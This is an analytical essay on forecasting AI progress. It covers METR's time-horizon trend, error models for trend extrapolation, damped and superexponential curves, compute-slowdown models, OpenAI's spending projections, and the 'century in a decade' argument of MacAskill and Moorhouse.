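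Farmer and Lafond developed the method for costs, but it works for any quantity that tends to grow exponentially. For example, the claim that AI will do month-long software tasks within five years of o3 requires 6.5 doublings. At 207 days per doubling, the central case gives 8.8, which is 2.3 more than needed. METR's series from 2019 to early 2025 contains about six yearly changes, so τ + τ²/m is 5 + 25/6, or 9.2. The spread of the forecast is K times the square root of 9.2, or about 3.0K. The errors follow Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution.

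The results then depend on K. The first row below assumes a trend with small shocks. The second assumes that the time horizon has the same ratio of shocks to drift as transistor prices, for which the yearly shock was about half the drift. The last uses a pattern that Farmer and Lafond found across technologies, in which K is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement, measured in natural logarithms.

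| Yearly shock K, in doublings | Tenth-percentile growth in five years | Chance of at least 6.5 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (calm trend) | 7.0 doublings | 94% |
| 0.85 (like transistors) | 5.0 doublings | 80% |
| 1.37 (the general pattern) | 2.7 doublings | 70% |

The claim holds at the tenth percentile only if the trend varies little from year to year. Six yearly changes are too few to rule out the other two rows. The last row also extrapolates beyond Farmer and Lafond's data, since the time horizon has grown faster than any technology they include, even DNA sequencing. Still, the table suggests that an interval of about two years is too narrow if shocks accumulate.

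"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" tested trend extrapolation by making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with what happened. The forecast errors for many different technologies fitted one distribution. For solar panels, the method gave roughly a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be at or above its 2013 level. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

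However, the test was biased in favor of trends by its choice of technologies. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity, because their improvement was not statistically significant over the whole record. A forecaster at the start of those records couldn't have known which ones to drop. In their data, shocks also tend to persist from one year to the next, which makes long-range errors larger than the simple formula implies. With a moderate carry-over (θ = 0.5 in their extended formula), the five-year error in the example would be about a quarter larger.

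Forecasters can extrapolate from a cause of progress instead of from calendar time. Wright's law, for example, predicts cost from cumulative production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found it only slightly more accurate than Moore's law, which extrapolates in time. The two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so checking a forecast against both is closer to one test than to two independent ones.

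### Damping the trend

A random walk widens the range of outcomes but leaves the central line straight. A *damped trend* makes the line itself flatten. Everette Gardner and Eddie McKenzie developed the method in the 1980s, when Gardner was forecasting demand for spare parts in the US Navy and worried about excess stock. If the trend is b per year and the damping parameter is φ, a number between 0 and 1, total growth over h years is

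b × (φ + φ² + … + φʰ).

Growth can never exceed b × φ/(1 − φ), however long the forecaster waits.

For time horizons, b is a number of doublings. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months, or three times a year, and φ is 0.8. The first year then brings 2.4 doublings, the second 1.9 and the fifth about 1. The total after five years is about 8 doublings, compared with 15 without damping, and it never passes 12. If the horizon starts at 16 hours, damping affects near targets much less than distant ones.

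| Target | Doublings needed | Without damping | With φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 2.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 3.4 years | 8.7 years |
| Forty work-years (80,000 hours) | 12.3 | 4.1 years | Never |

Month-long tasks stay out of reach forever only if the damping parameter φ is below about 0.53, so a φ of 0.8 leaves a margin of 0.27. In *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, Gardner (2015) interprets φ/(1 − φ) as the average number of periods before a trend changes to a new slope. That is four years when φ is 0.8 and just over one year when it is 0.53. He thinks a forecaster might as well ignore the trend when φ is below about 0.5. A forecaster who denies that month-long tasks will ever arrive would therefore have to give METR's trend almost no weight,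 even though the horizon had been growing for more than six years.

The evidence for damping is good in its own field. Armstrong and colleagues found eight papers that measured its effect on variable or unstable series. Damping reduced forecast error by 12% on average and helped in all but one. When Gardner and McKenzie let software choose φ for 3,003 series from a forecasting competition, it damped the trend in 84% of them and allowed a strong, undamped trend in only about 12%. Gardner also cites a review of 30 years of published forecasts about technologies and markets, which found the largest errors in forecasts that relied on accelerating growth.

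It is less clear that AI belongs with those series. Gardner warns that damping a strong trend may underestimate its growth. Armstrong and colleagues define a conservative forecast as one "consistent with cumulative knowledge about the present and the past", which differs from a conservative case. Computer performance had kept doubling for half a century, so by their definition it would not be conservative to damp Moore's law without strong evidence that its causes had weakened.

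They do recommend damping when the forecast horizon is longer than the historical record. Gardner finds this too cautious, since he often has good reasons to expect growth despite a short record. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a golden rule?*, accept the main ideas but object to applying them automatically, because no single extrapolation method suits every problem. For AI, then, damping is more useful as a stress test than as a correction to the central case. METR's short record is a reason for some damping, but it doesn't show that φ should be 0.8.

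### The shape of the curve

A forecaster can also assume that the trend will accelerate. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), from the AI Futures Project, forecasts when an *automated coder* will arrive, meaning an AI that can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. The model starts from METR's trend, then estimates the time horizon an automated coder would need and the effective compute required to reach that horizon. It allows for slower growth in compute and for AI speeding up AI research.

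The model also assumes by default that horizons grow superexponentially, with each doubling easier than the last. Its builders argue that some future AI will outperform people at tasks of every length, and so have an infinite horizon. An exponential curve never becomes infinite, so on this argument the real curve must eventually bend upwards. Even if they are right, the bend might not start until after an automated coder arrives.

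In a simple model based on calendar time, the time horizon starts at 16 hours and first doubles in 131 days. If every doubling takes equally long, the horizon reaches a work-month after about 440 days and ten work-years after about 1,350. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, those figures fall to 390 and 870, and the horizon becomes infinite after 1,310 days. If each takes 10% longer, they rise to 500 and 2,180. All three curves reach a work-month within four months of each other, so data up to that point would hardly distinguish them, but the slowest takes two and a half times as long as the fastest to reach ten work-years.

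The choice between a superexponential and an exponential curve also has a large effect in the full model. One commenter who switched the setting to exponential did not get an automated coder until 2042. According to the METR note, the parameter controlling this effect can move the date anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data for setting it. Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, got late 2030 with his own settings, then moved his overall median to mid-2032 to allow for flaws in the model and possible data shortages. He put the 90th percentile at 2085. A forecaster who tests an early date using only the superexponential curve does not account for the main source of uncertainty, which is the choice of curve.

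In August 2026 the model's builders, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, reduced their reliance on time horizons. They acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways to estimate the effective compute required, one based on revenue and one on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They prefer uplift because they are less uncertain about how much of it would indicate an automated coder.

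The simplest uplift calculation assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20x for the automated coder. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

| Assumption changed | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
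| Requirement of 32x instead of 20x | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 10 months instead of 5 | Early 2030 |
| Uplift today of 1.04x instead of 2x | Spring 2030 |

The requirement has little effect, as the builders hoped. Today's uplift does matter, but the evidence about it is poor. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. That figure comes from a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. At the high end, an internal survey at Anthropic averaged 4x. METR later dismissed a different set of informal staff polls at the company as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

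Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for an automated coder, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But each method only sets how much effective compute an automated coder needs. All three then use the same model to project when developers will have that much, so their agreement doesn't test that projection.

Differences between the forecasters are greatest at the slow end. All their dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

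| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland built the model together. Their medians are just over two years apart, but their 90th percentiles are 40 years apart, so a claim about 2035 easily holds in Kokotajlo's slow case but fails in Lifland's.

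### When the causes change

An extrapolation's stated error applies only if whatever produced the trend continues. The December post gives an extreme example. Data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, put the revenue of leading AI companies at about $20 billion, growing 4.1x a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion a year, close to the size of today's world economy, around the end of 2031. The trend would almost certainly have to slow before then, but past revenue can't show when.

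The causes of a trend can also change while the trend continues. METR spent August to October 2026 reviewing internal data at Anthropic. According to Infobae, METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. If METR is right, recent growth depends partly on the help researchers get from AI tools, which was probably a minor factor when METR's series began in 2019.

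A scenario lets the forecaster change a cause directly. Newsroom America credits recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and receives rewards for success. Suppose that developers could expand this training quickly only once, and that this caused the fast growth since 2024. Horizons would then keep their gains but return to doubling every 196 days. Starting from 16 hours, they would reach a work-month in about 665 days, as in the slowest row of the table of fitting windows. Unlike that row, the scenario gives a reason for the slowdown, so readers can watch for evidence of it, but it doesn't provide a probability.

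The AI Futures Model is meant to combine the two approaches by running many simulations with different settings to assign probabilities to possibilities such as slower compute growth or a differently shaped curve. Its builders say that only some of the settings are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses. The resulting percentiles look like Farmer and Lafond's but lack a comparable record of tests.

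A halt in compute growth lies further outside the data than any of these cases, because every model in METR's series came out while training compute was growing several-fold a year. Adjusting the window or damping parameter cannot show how fast horizons would grow if compute stopped growing. To estimate that, a forecaster needs an explicit model of how capability depends on compute.

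## Forecasting capability when compute growth slows

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a small model to explore what would happen to METR's time-horizon trend if AI companies could no longer expand their computing power at the pace of recent years. In the model, time-horizon growth slows in proportion to compute growth.

### From compute growth to time-horizon growth

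The model has two equations. One gives the time horizon Y as a function F of effective compute:

Y = F(A × C).

C is training compute and A is a multiplier for algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. The other equation describes how A grows, and comes from economists' models of how research produces ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A improves, ∝ means "is proportional to", and E is experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas before they train a final model. λ sets how much additional experiments speed up progress, and β sets how much harder improvements become to find as A rises. The equation does not include research labor by humans or AI systems.

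The link between compute and time horizons follows in four steps.

1. Dividing the equation for dA/dt by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β.
2. If E grows steadily and A lags behind, that ratio rises and A speeds up. If A runs ahead, the ratio falls and A slows down. A therefore settles at a growth rate λ/β times that of E. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that half of any gap closes within months when compute is growing as fast as it has been.
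3. The growth rate of A × C is the growth rate of A plus that of C. If a company divides its research compute between experiments and training in constant proportions, both grow at the same rate g, and effective compute grows at (1 + λ/β) × g.
4. From 2019 to 2025, compute and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates. Each 1% of extra effective compute must therefore have bought the same percentage gain in time horizon throughout, which makes F a power law: Y is proportional to (A × C)^γ, where γ is a constant.

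The result is

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

If the growth rate of compute, g, halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too, and a doubling time of 7 months becomes 14 months. Over five years, the horizon then grows about 20-fold instead of 380-fold. These growth rates are logarithmic, so halving 4x a year gives 2x a year.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and use an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Together, these estimates imply that horizons grow nearly as fast as compute, which matches OpenAI's past data. The forecast doesn't depend on either estimate, because it takes the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth directly from the past data. It does assume that this ratio will stay the same.

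### Testing the power law

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family come in several sizes but share the same algorithms, so A stays fixed while C varies. If F is a power law, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families. They inferred the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores and ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

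They fitted one slope to 30 data points and let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level. The shared slope had an R² of 0.906, so it explained about 91% of the variation left after allowing for the starting levels. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same data, which suits some sizes better than others. When the team replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have produced an equally good model, R² rose to 0.949.

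They don't consider this decisive, because it rests on only two families, some levelling off remained at the top, and other models of AI progress could produce the same straight lines. The test also holds algorithms fixed, so it can't test the equation for algorithmic progress. Evidence that experimental compute drives that progress has to come from elsewhere.

The data constrain the model only loosely. Whitfill and colleagues estimated past algorithmic progress by subtracting the growth in training compute from the growth in effective compute implied by METR's time horizons. Their estimate of about 3.5x a year is close to earlier ones, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9x to 37x.

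### Why harder milestones slip further

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate and that compute would continue to grow after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, compute follows its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

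In the model, AI then reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the trend. At 80% reliability, it reaches that horizon seven years later than on the trend.

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Suppose the slowdown cuts time-horizon growth to a third of its old rate two years before the trend would have reached one-month tasks at 50% reliability. Those two years of progress now take six, a delay of four years. The 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by a bit over two doublings, or about 1.3 years at the old rate, so reaching one-month tasks at 80% reliability takes 3.3 years' worth of progress at the old rate after the slowdown begins.

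| Milestone | Years after the slowdown, on the trend | Years at a third of the pace | Delay in this example | Delay in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week, 50% | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 years | 2 years |
| One month, 50% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 years | 4 years |
| One month, 80% | 3.3 | 9.9 | 6.6 years | 7 years |

A slowdown also means that errors in the starting level shift forecast dates further. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This shift equals 1.2 doublings, which would take about eight months at the old pace and two years at a third of it.

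### Why compute growth might slow

The forecast relies on one company's spending plan, but there is also a general argument for a slowdown. Edelman and Ho (2025), writing for Epoch AI, argue that investors won't risk a thousandfold expansion at once because the returns are uncertain. Investors will instead pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to fund the next. The wait gets longer each time because larger projects have longer *lead times* (the time between planning a new model and deploying it).

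| Investment in compute | What the company needs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | About zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new cutting-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

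Edelman and Ho's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, although they give eight months at one point and think four is possible. In 2025, OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2x a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. A trillion dollars is less than two tenfold increases away, but the delays accumulate from one increase to the next.

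If spending rises from $15 billion to $1 trillion in ten years, it grows about 1.5x a year. If each dollar also bought 1.7x as much computing power every year, compute would grow 2.6x a year instead of 3.7x. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a seven-month doubling time would then lengthen to about ten months. This slowdown in compute growth is much milder than the one they took from OpenAI's projections.

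Edelman and Ho also list reasons why the effect could be weaker. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although such projects usually take one to two years. Governments could pay for a crash programme, and companies could apply for permits before they have the money. If better benchmarks showed in advance what a model would earn, investors wouldn't need to wait until it was deployed.

Lead times also limit a company's total compute more directly than they limit the size of its training runs. Edelman and Ho expect that companies could keep enlarging those runs 5x a year for another year or two by giving them a larger share of the total. Whitfill and colleagues put training at a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, based on Epoch AI's analysis of its 2024 spending. If total research compute doubles each year from that starting point while training compute grows fivefold, the model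 gives a rough estimate that time horizons grow 2.6x in the first year instead of 1.8x. In the second year, horizons grow another 2.1x, but compute for experiments stops growing, and training takes up more than 60% of the total by the end of the year. The company can't repeat this for a third year, because training would need more compute than it has.

### Which assumptions are cautious

The model's forecast of when AI will do month-long tasks combines cautious assumptions, which make the date later, with generous ones.

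| Assumption | Effect on the forecast date |
|---|---|
| AI systems don't speed up AI research | Later |
| Human researchers don't affect progress | Slightly later, if staff numbers would keep growing |
| OpenAI's 2025 plan stands for the whole industry | Later, if a rival's compute grows faster |
| More compute always buys the same proportional gain | Earlier, if returns diminish |
| Computing power per dollar keeps improving at its past rate | Earlier, if chip progress slows |
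| New compute leads to better models at once | Earlier |

Leaving out human researchers makes little difference. Whitfill and colleagues tried a version that includes research staff, whose numbers keep growing at OpenAI's rate of 1.6x a year. In that version, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so time horizons double in just under 13 months instead of 14. Even that small gain disappears if hiring slows along with compute, which is plausible because the same investors pay for both.

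AI labour could matter far more. If AI systems count as researchers too, Whitfill and colleagues' equation with staff included implies that when compute growth falls from 4x to 2x a year, total research labour would have to grow about 6.7x a year, instead of 1.6x, to keep time horizons on their old trend. But this equation assumes that extra labour can make up for scarce experiments without limit, which is doubtful. Their main model allows no substitution at all, and they say it applies only while compute is the bottleneck.

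The assumption of constant returns to training compute is generous, and the forecast is very sensitive to it. The levelling off among the largest Llama and Qwen models weakly suggests that returns diminish. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the fit improved slightly, to an R² of 0.972, and the delay to one-week tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven. The trend would reach such tasks around 2028, so the longer delay moves them to around 2035. Month-long tasks would then arrive after 2035, whereas the main version has them arriving two years before that date.

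Fithian found an easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which is independent evidence against constant returns. If part of the past growth came from that stretch, the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth that Whitfill and colleagues extrapolate is too high for longer tasks. Their model's dates could therefore be too early, although excluding a software feedback loop could make them too late.

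### OpenAI's newer plans

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI expected to spend over $9 billion on training that year and $19 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. By early 2026, it had raised its 2026 forecast to $32 billion and expected to spend about $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

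Briefly's *OpenAI doesn't expect to be profitable until at least 2030*, a summary of a Fast Company article, has figures for the later years: $121 billion for research computing in 2028, slightly more in 2029, and less than $100 billion in 2030. (The summary has "$100 million" for 2030, evidently a slip, since the yearly figures add up to about $440 billion only if it means billion.)

The table converts this plan into time horizons. It assumes that each dollar buys 1.7x more computing power every year and that horizons grow as fast as computing power, as they did in OpenAI's past data.

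| Period | Growth in research spending | Growth in research compute | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2027 | 2.0x | 3.5x | 7 months |
| 2027 to 2028 | 1.9x | 3.2x | 7 months |
| 2028 to 2029 | About 1.0x | 1.7x | 16 months |
| 2029 to 2030 | About 0.8x | 1.4x | 26 months |

The larger budget raises the level of compute, but the slowdown still comes in 2028. Spending $32 billion in 2026 instead of $19 billion is a 1.7x increase, equivalent to about five months of progress at the old rate.

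Later reports put total spending higher. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, describes an increase in the projection to 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports a larger figure from a presentation OpenAI prepared for a computing deal. She warns that the $600 billion covered compute while the $856 billion covers "computing power and infrastructure", so part of the difference may come from what each figure includes.

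The early-2026 plan allowed $665 billion for training and running models. If OpenAI spent the whole $191 billion difference on research compute in 2029 and 2030, which is a generous assumption, research spending would grow about 1.4x a year after 2028, and the doubling time would be about nine and a half months. So the higher plans could remove most of the slowdown, but only if OpenAI spends the extra money on research late in the decade rather than on serving customers or buildings.

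These are projections for investors, and they change every few months. In early 2026, OpenAI expected to burn $25 billion in cash in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027. By December it was on track for $45 billion and $40 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), so the two-year total hardly changed, but much of the burn moved from 2027 to 2026. A forecast for the industry also shouldn't depend on OpenAI alone. If its compute growth slows in 2028 and a rival's doesn't, the rival will probably have the longest time horizon.

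### Measured time horizons since the paper

The model's slowdown starts around 2028, so measurements from 2026 can't test it. They can test the trend the model follows until then, and time horizons have grown much faster than that trend. At seven months per doubling, time horizons would have risen from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 to about six hours a year later, but Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. METR changed its tasks in between, which accounts for some of the difference. In a January 2026 note for METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors estimated that time horizons had grown about sixfold over the previous nine months, doubling every three and a half months.

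A higher starting point greatly reduces the effect of a slowdown in 2028. The next table starts from 16 hours at 50% reliability in April 2026 and from 80,000 Hours' figure of about three hours at 80% reliability in September 2026. Horizons double every seven months until mid-2028 and then follow one of three paths.

| Compute after mid-2028 | One-month tasks at 50% | One-month tasks at 80% |
|---|---|---|
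| Old trend continues | Spring 2028 | Early 2030 |
| Higher plan, with all the extra money going to research | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2030 |
| Early-2026 plan | Spring 2028 | Late 2033 |

In this update, AI can do one-month tasks with 50% reliability before the slowdown begins, five years earlier than in the paper. The date for 80% reliability still depends heavily on compute. The update uses the slow seven-month doubling time but keeps the paper's other assumptions, which are generous, and the 16-hour estimate is at the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

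The version with diminishing returns has fared worse. A 40-hour week is only 1.3 doublings beyond 16 hours, so the doubling time would have to stretch to more than six years for one-week tasks to arrive as late as 2035. Returns may still diminish, but on METR's tasks they can hardly have diminished as fast as that version implied.

The faster growth is also a problem for the main version, because in the model time horizons can grow twice as fast only if research compute does too. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly tripled in each of the two years to 2025, from 0.2 gigawatts to 0.6 and then 1.9, according to company figures reported by Tom's Hardware (2026). Those figures include capacity for serving customers, so they are only a rough guide to research compute, but they show no acceleration.

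The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that the near-doubling of Anthropic's pace was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute". This doesn't rule out faster growth in experimental compute, which would fit the model. But METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research, which Whitfill and colleagues leave out.

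METR says that much of the evidence behind its conclusion can be interpreted in several ways. According to Infobae, the benchmark index behind METR's estimate covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam's data on real research tasks inside OpenAI show much slower growth than METR's benchmark trend.

A change in training methods could also explain some of the acceleration. Epoch AI found that on three of four capability measures, reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Developers began using more reinforcement learning and more inference compute at about the same time, so Epoch could not separate the causes. Whitfill and colleagues' equations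 have no separate term for inference compute, and their case for a power law depends on steady past growth. If time horizons began growing faster while research compute did not, the ratio Whitfill and colleagues carry forward has already changed, and even an accurate compute forecast would give the wrong dates.

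## Whether AI would speed up science even if scaling stopped

Compute may limit the length of tasks that a single AI model can complete, but a company can run many copies of the model. If the copies can do research, the research workforce can keep growing after training runs stop getting bigger. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) build a conservative case on this, claiming that once AI systems can do the work of human researchers, a century of technological progress will probably fit into a decade, even if training compute stops growing. They imagine every discovery and invention made between 1925 and 2025 arriving by 1935, with the Moon landing in mid-1929. The claim assumes that the world doesn't agree to slow AI down.

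### Growth in AI research effort

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure *AI research effort* by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI research effort grows much faster, and they estimate its growth by multiplying two rates.

Two trends let developers run more copies of an AI model each year at the same level of ability. The first is growth in inference efficiency, or how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens (fragments of words) from its GPT-3.5 model. By early 2025, a million tokens from a better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold fall in under three years, or roughly 10x a year. The second is growth in inference compute, the computing power used to run AI models, which is estimated at 2.5x a year. Together, these trends let developers run 25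 times as many copies each year.

At that rate, AI research effort would grow from 4% of the human total one year before parity to 25 times the human total one year after it. Within those two years, AI would go from adding little to total research effort to accounting for most of it.

The conservative scenario covers the decade after parity. In it, training runs can't grow because there isn't enough power, and there is no software feedback loop, although MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a loop is about as likely as not to accelerate progress.

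| | Current growth | Conservative scenario | Total over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5x a year | None | 1x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x a year | 2.5x a year | About 10,000x |
| Inference compute | 2.5x a year | 2x a year | About 1,000x |
| AI research effort | At least 25x a year | 5x a year | About 10 million x |

Inference efficiency today improves 10x because larger training runs and better algorithms let developers build a small model that matches last year's big one. In the scenario where scaling stops, only the algorithms still improve, so the gain drops to 2.5x.

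Later in the paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI research capability would grow ten billion-fold in the decade after parity if compute scaling halted. That is a thousand times too high, since fivefold annual growth over ten years gives 5¹⁰, or about ten million. The web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) has the same error. It doesn't affect the argument much, because even a ten million-fold increase is far more than MacAskill and Moorhouse think they need.

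They also say that AI research effort would grow "100x faster" than human research effort in this scenario. That figure is the ratio of yearly growth percentages, 400% to 4%, which exaggerates the difference when growth is this fast. AI research effort would double about every five months and human research effort about every 18 years, which makes AI's growth about 41 times as fast.

The choice of measure also affects their claim that total research effort would still grow far faster than before if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. If the annual growth rate fell to a hundredth of today's 2,400%, AI research effort would grow by 24% a year, six times the human rate. But if each doubling took 100 times as long, it would grow by only 3.3% a year, more slowly than human research effort does now.

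### How much research a century of progress takes

To turn research effort into technological progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use an equation from growth economics. It has the same form as the one Whitfill and colleagues use for algorithms:

growth rate of T = α × S^λ × T^(−β).

T is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. λ and β represent two kinds of diminishing returns. λ is below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast. β again reflects how much harder ideas become to find, and MacAskill and Moorhouse set it at 2.4. They take both values from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while the pace of progress stayed roughly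 constant.

If research effort grows 4% a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. Here "technology" means total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. At that rate, technology rises about 3.5-fold in a century, so a "century in a decade" means the same rise in ten years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the research effort this would take in two steps.

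1. To make progress ten times as fast immediately, research effort must jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
2. To keep progress that fast while ideas get harder to find, research effort must also grow ten times as fast as it does now. They take this to be 40% a year, which multiplies effort by 29 over the decade.

The product is about 620, so they give the required growth as 600-fold, or 1.9x a year. This is somewhat low, because ten years of 4% growth compounds to 48%, not 40%. Using 48% for each year raises the total to about 1,100-fold. Research effort is also unlikely to jump 21-fold on the first day. If it rises at a steady rate from the human level, the required growth is about 2,600-fold, or 2.2x a year.

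Research also needs laboratories, materials and people to handle them. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by splitting research effort into thinking (C) and physical inputs (P):

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3.

Labour's share of US spending on research and development is 0.7. If physical inputs don't grow at all, the amount of thinking must grow by 600^(1/0.7), or about 9,300-fold, to have the effect of a 600-fold rise in research effort. This is close to the 10,000-fold requirement adopted to allow for physical experiments.

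| Requirement | Over the decade | Break-even growth | Margin at 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking alone, authors' figure | 600x | 1.9x a year | 3.1 |
| Thinking alone, steady growth | 2,600x | 2.2x a year | 2.8 |
| Physical inputs fixed, authors' figure | 10,000x | 2.5x a year | 2.5 |
| Physical inputs fixed, steady growth | 75,000x | 3.1x a year | 1.9 |

The claim holds in every row. Even under the strictest requirement, the scenario has more than a hundred times the growth it needs. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that thinking alone would bring more than 300 years' worth of progress in the decade. Their equation gives that figure when run in yearly steps, and about 280 years with continuous growth. With physical inputs fixed, it gives about 170 years.

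MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the claim would still hold if AI research effort grew less than half as fast as in the conservative scenario. Half as many doublings would give a 3,200-fold increase. That is enough if scientific progress depends only on thinking, but not if it also depends on physical inputs and those stay fixed.

### Better algorithms without bigger training runs

These margins are based on growth of 5x a year. Half of that growth, in logarithmic terms, comes from algorithms that keep improving while training runs stay the same size. In their "moderate" projection, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that training compute grows 2.5x a year but algorithmic efficiency improves only 2x a year. The conservative scenario therefore assumes faster algorithmic progress than the moderate one, despite using less training compute.

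The moderate projection ties algorithmic progress to compute. In the past, each tenfold increase in training compute came with a roughly 5.4-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, and the projection assumes this will continue. The same rule would give no gain in the conservative scenario, where training compute stops growing. That is probably too pessimistic, since the rule only describes two trends that happened together. But Whitfill and colleagues also make algorithmic progress depend on compute, in their case the compute researchers use for experiments.

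The scenario leaves some compute for experiments, because inference compute still doubles every year and MacAskill and Moorhouse count experiments inside AI companies as part of it. If the compute for experiments also doubled each year, Whitfill and colleagues' estimate for OpenAI would imply efficiency gains of about 1.9x a year. But a chip that is running an experiment can't run an AI researcher at the same time, so a company would have to choose between the two uses.

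The step from training efficiency to inference efficiency is also doubtful. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that doubling effective training compute halves the cost of running a model of a given ability. But in a footnote they give a theoretical argument that, for language models, halving the cost takes four times as much effective training compute. If so, algorithms that are 2.5x as efficient in training would be only about 1.6x as efficient in use. The fall in prices supports the more generous assumption, but prices also fall because companies compete.

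The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the conservative scenario | AI research effort per year | Over the decade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5x | 10 million x |
| Algorithms improve 1.9x a year | 3.9x | 740,000x |
| Halving running costs takes 4x the effective training compute | 3.2x | 100,000x |
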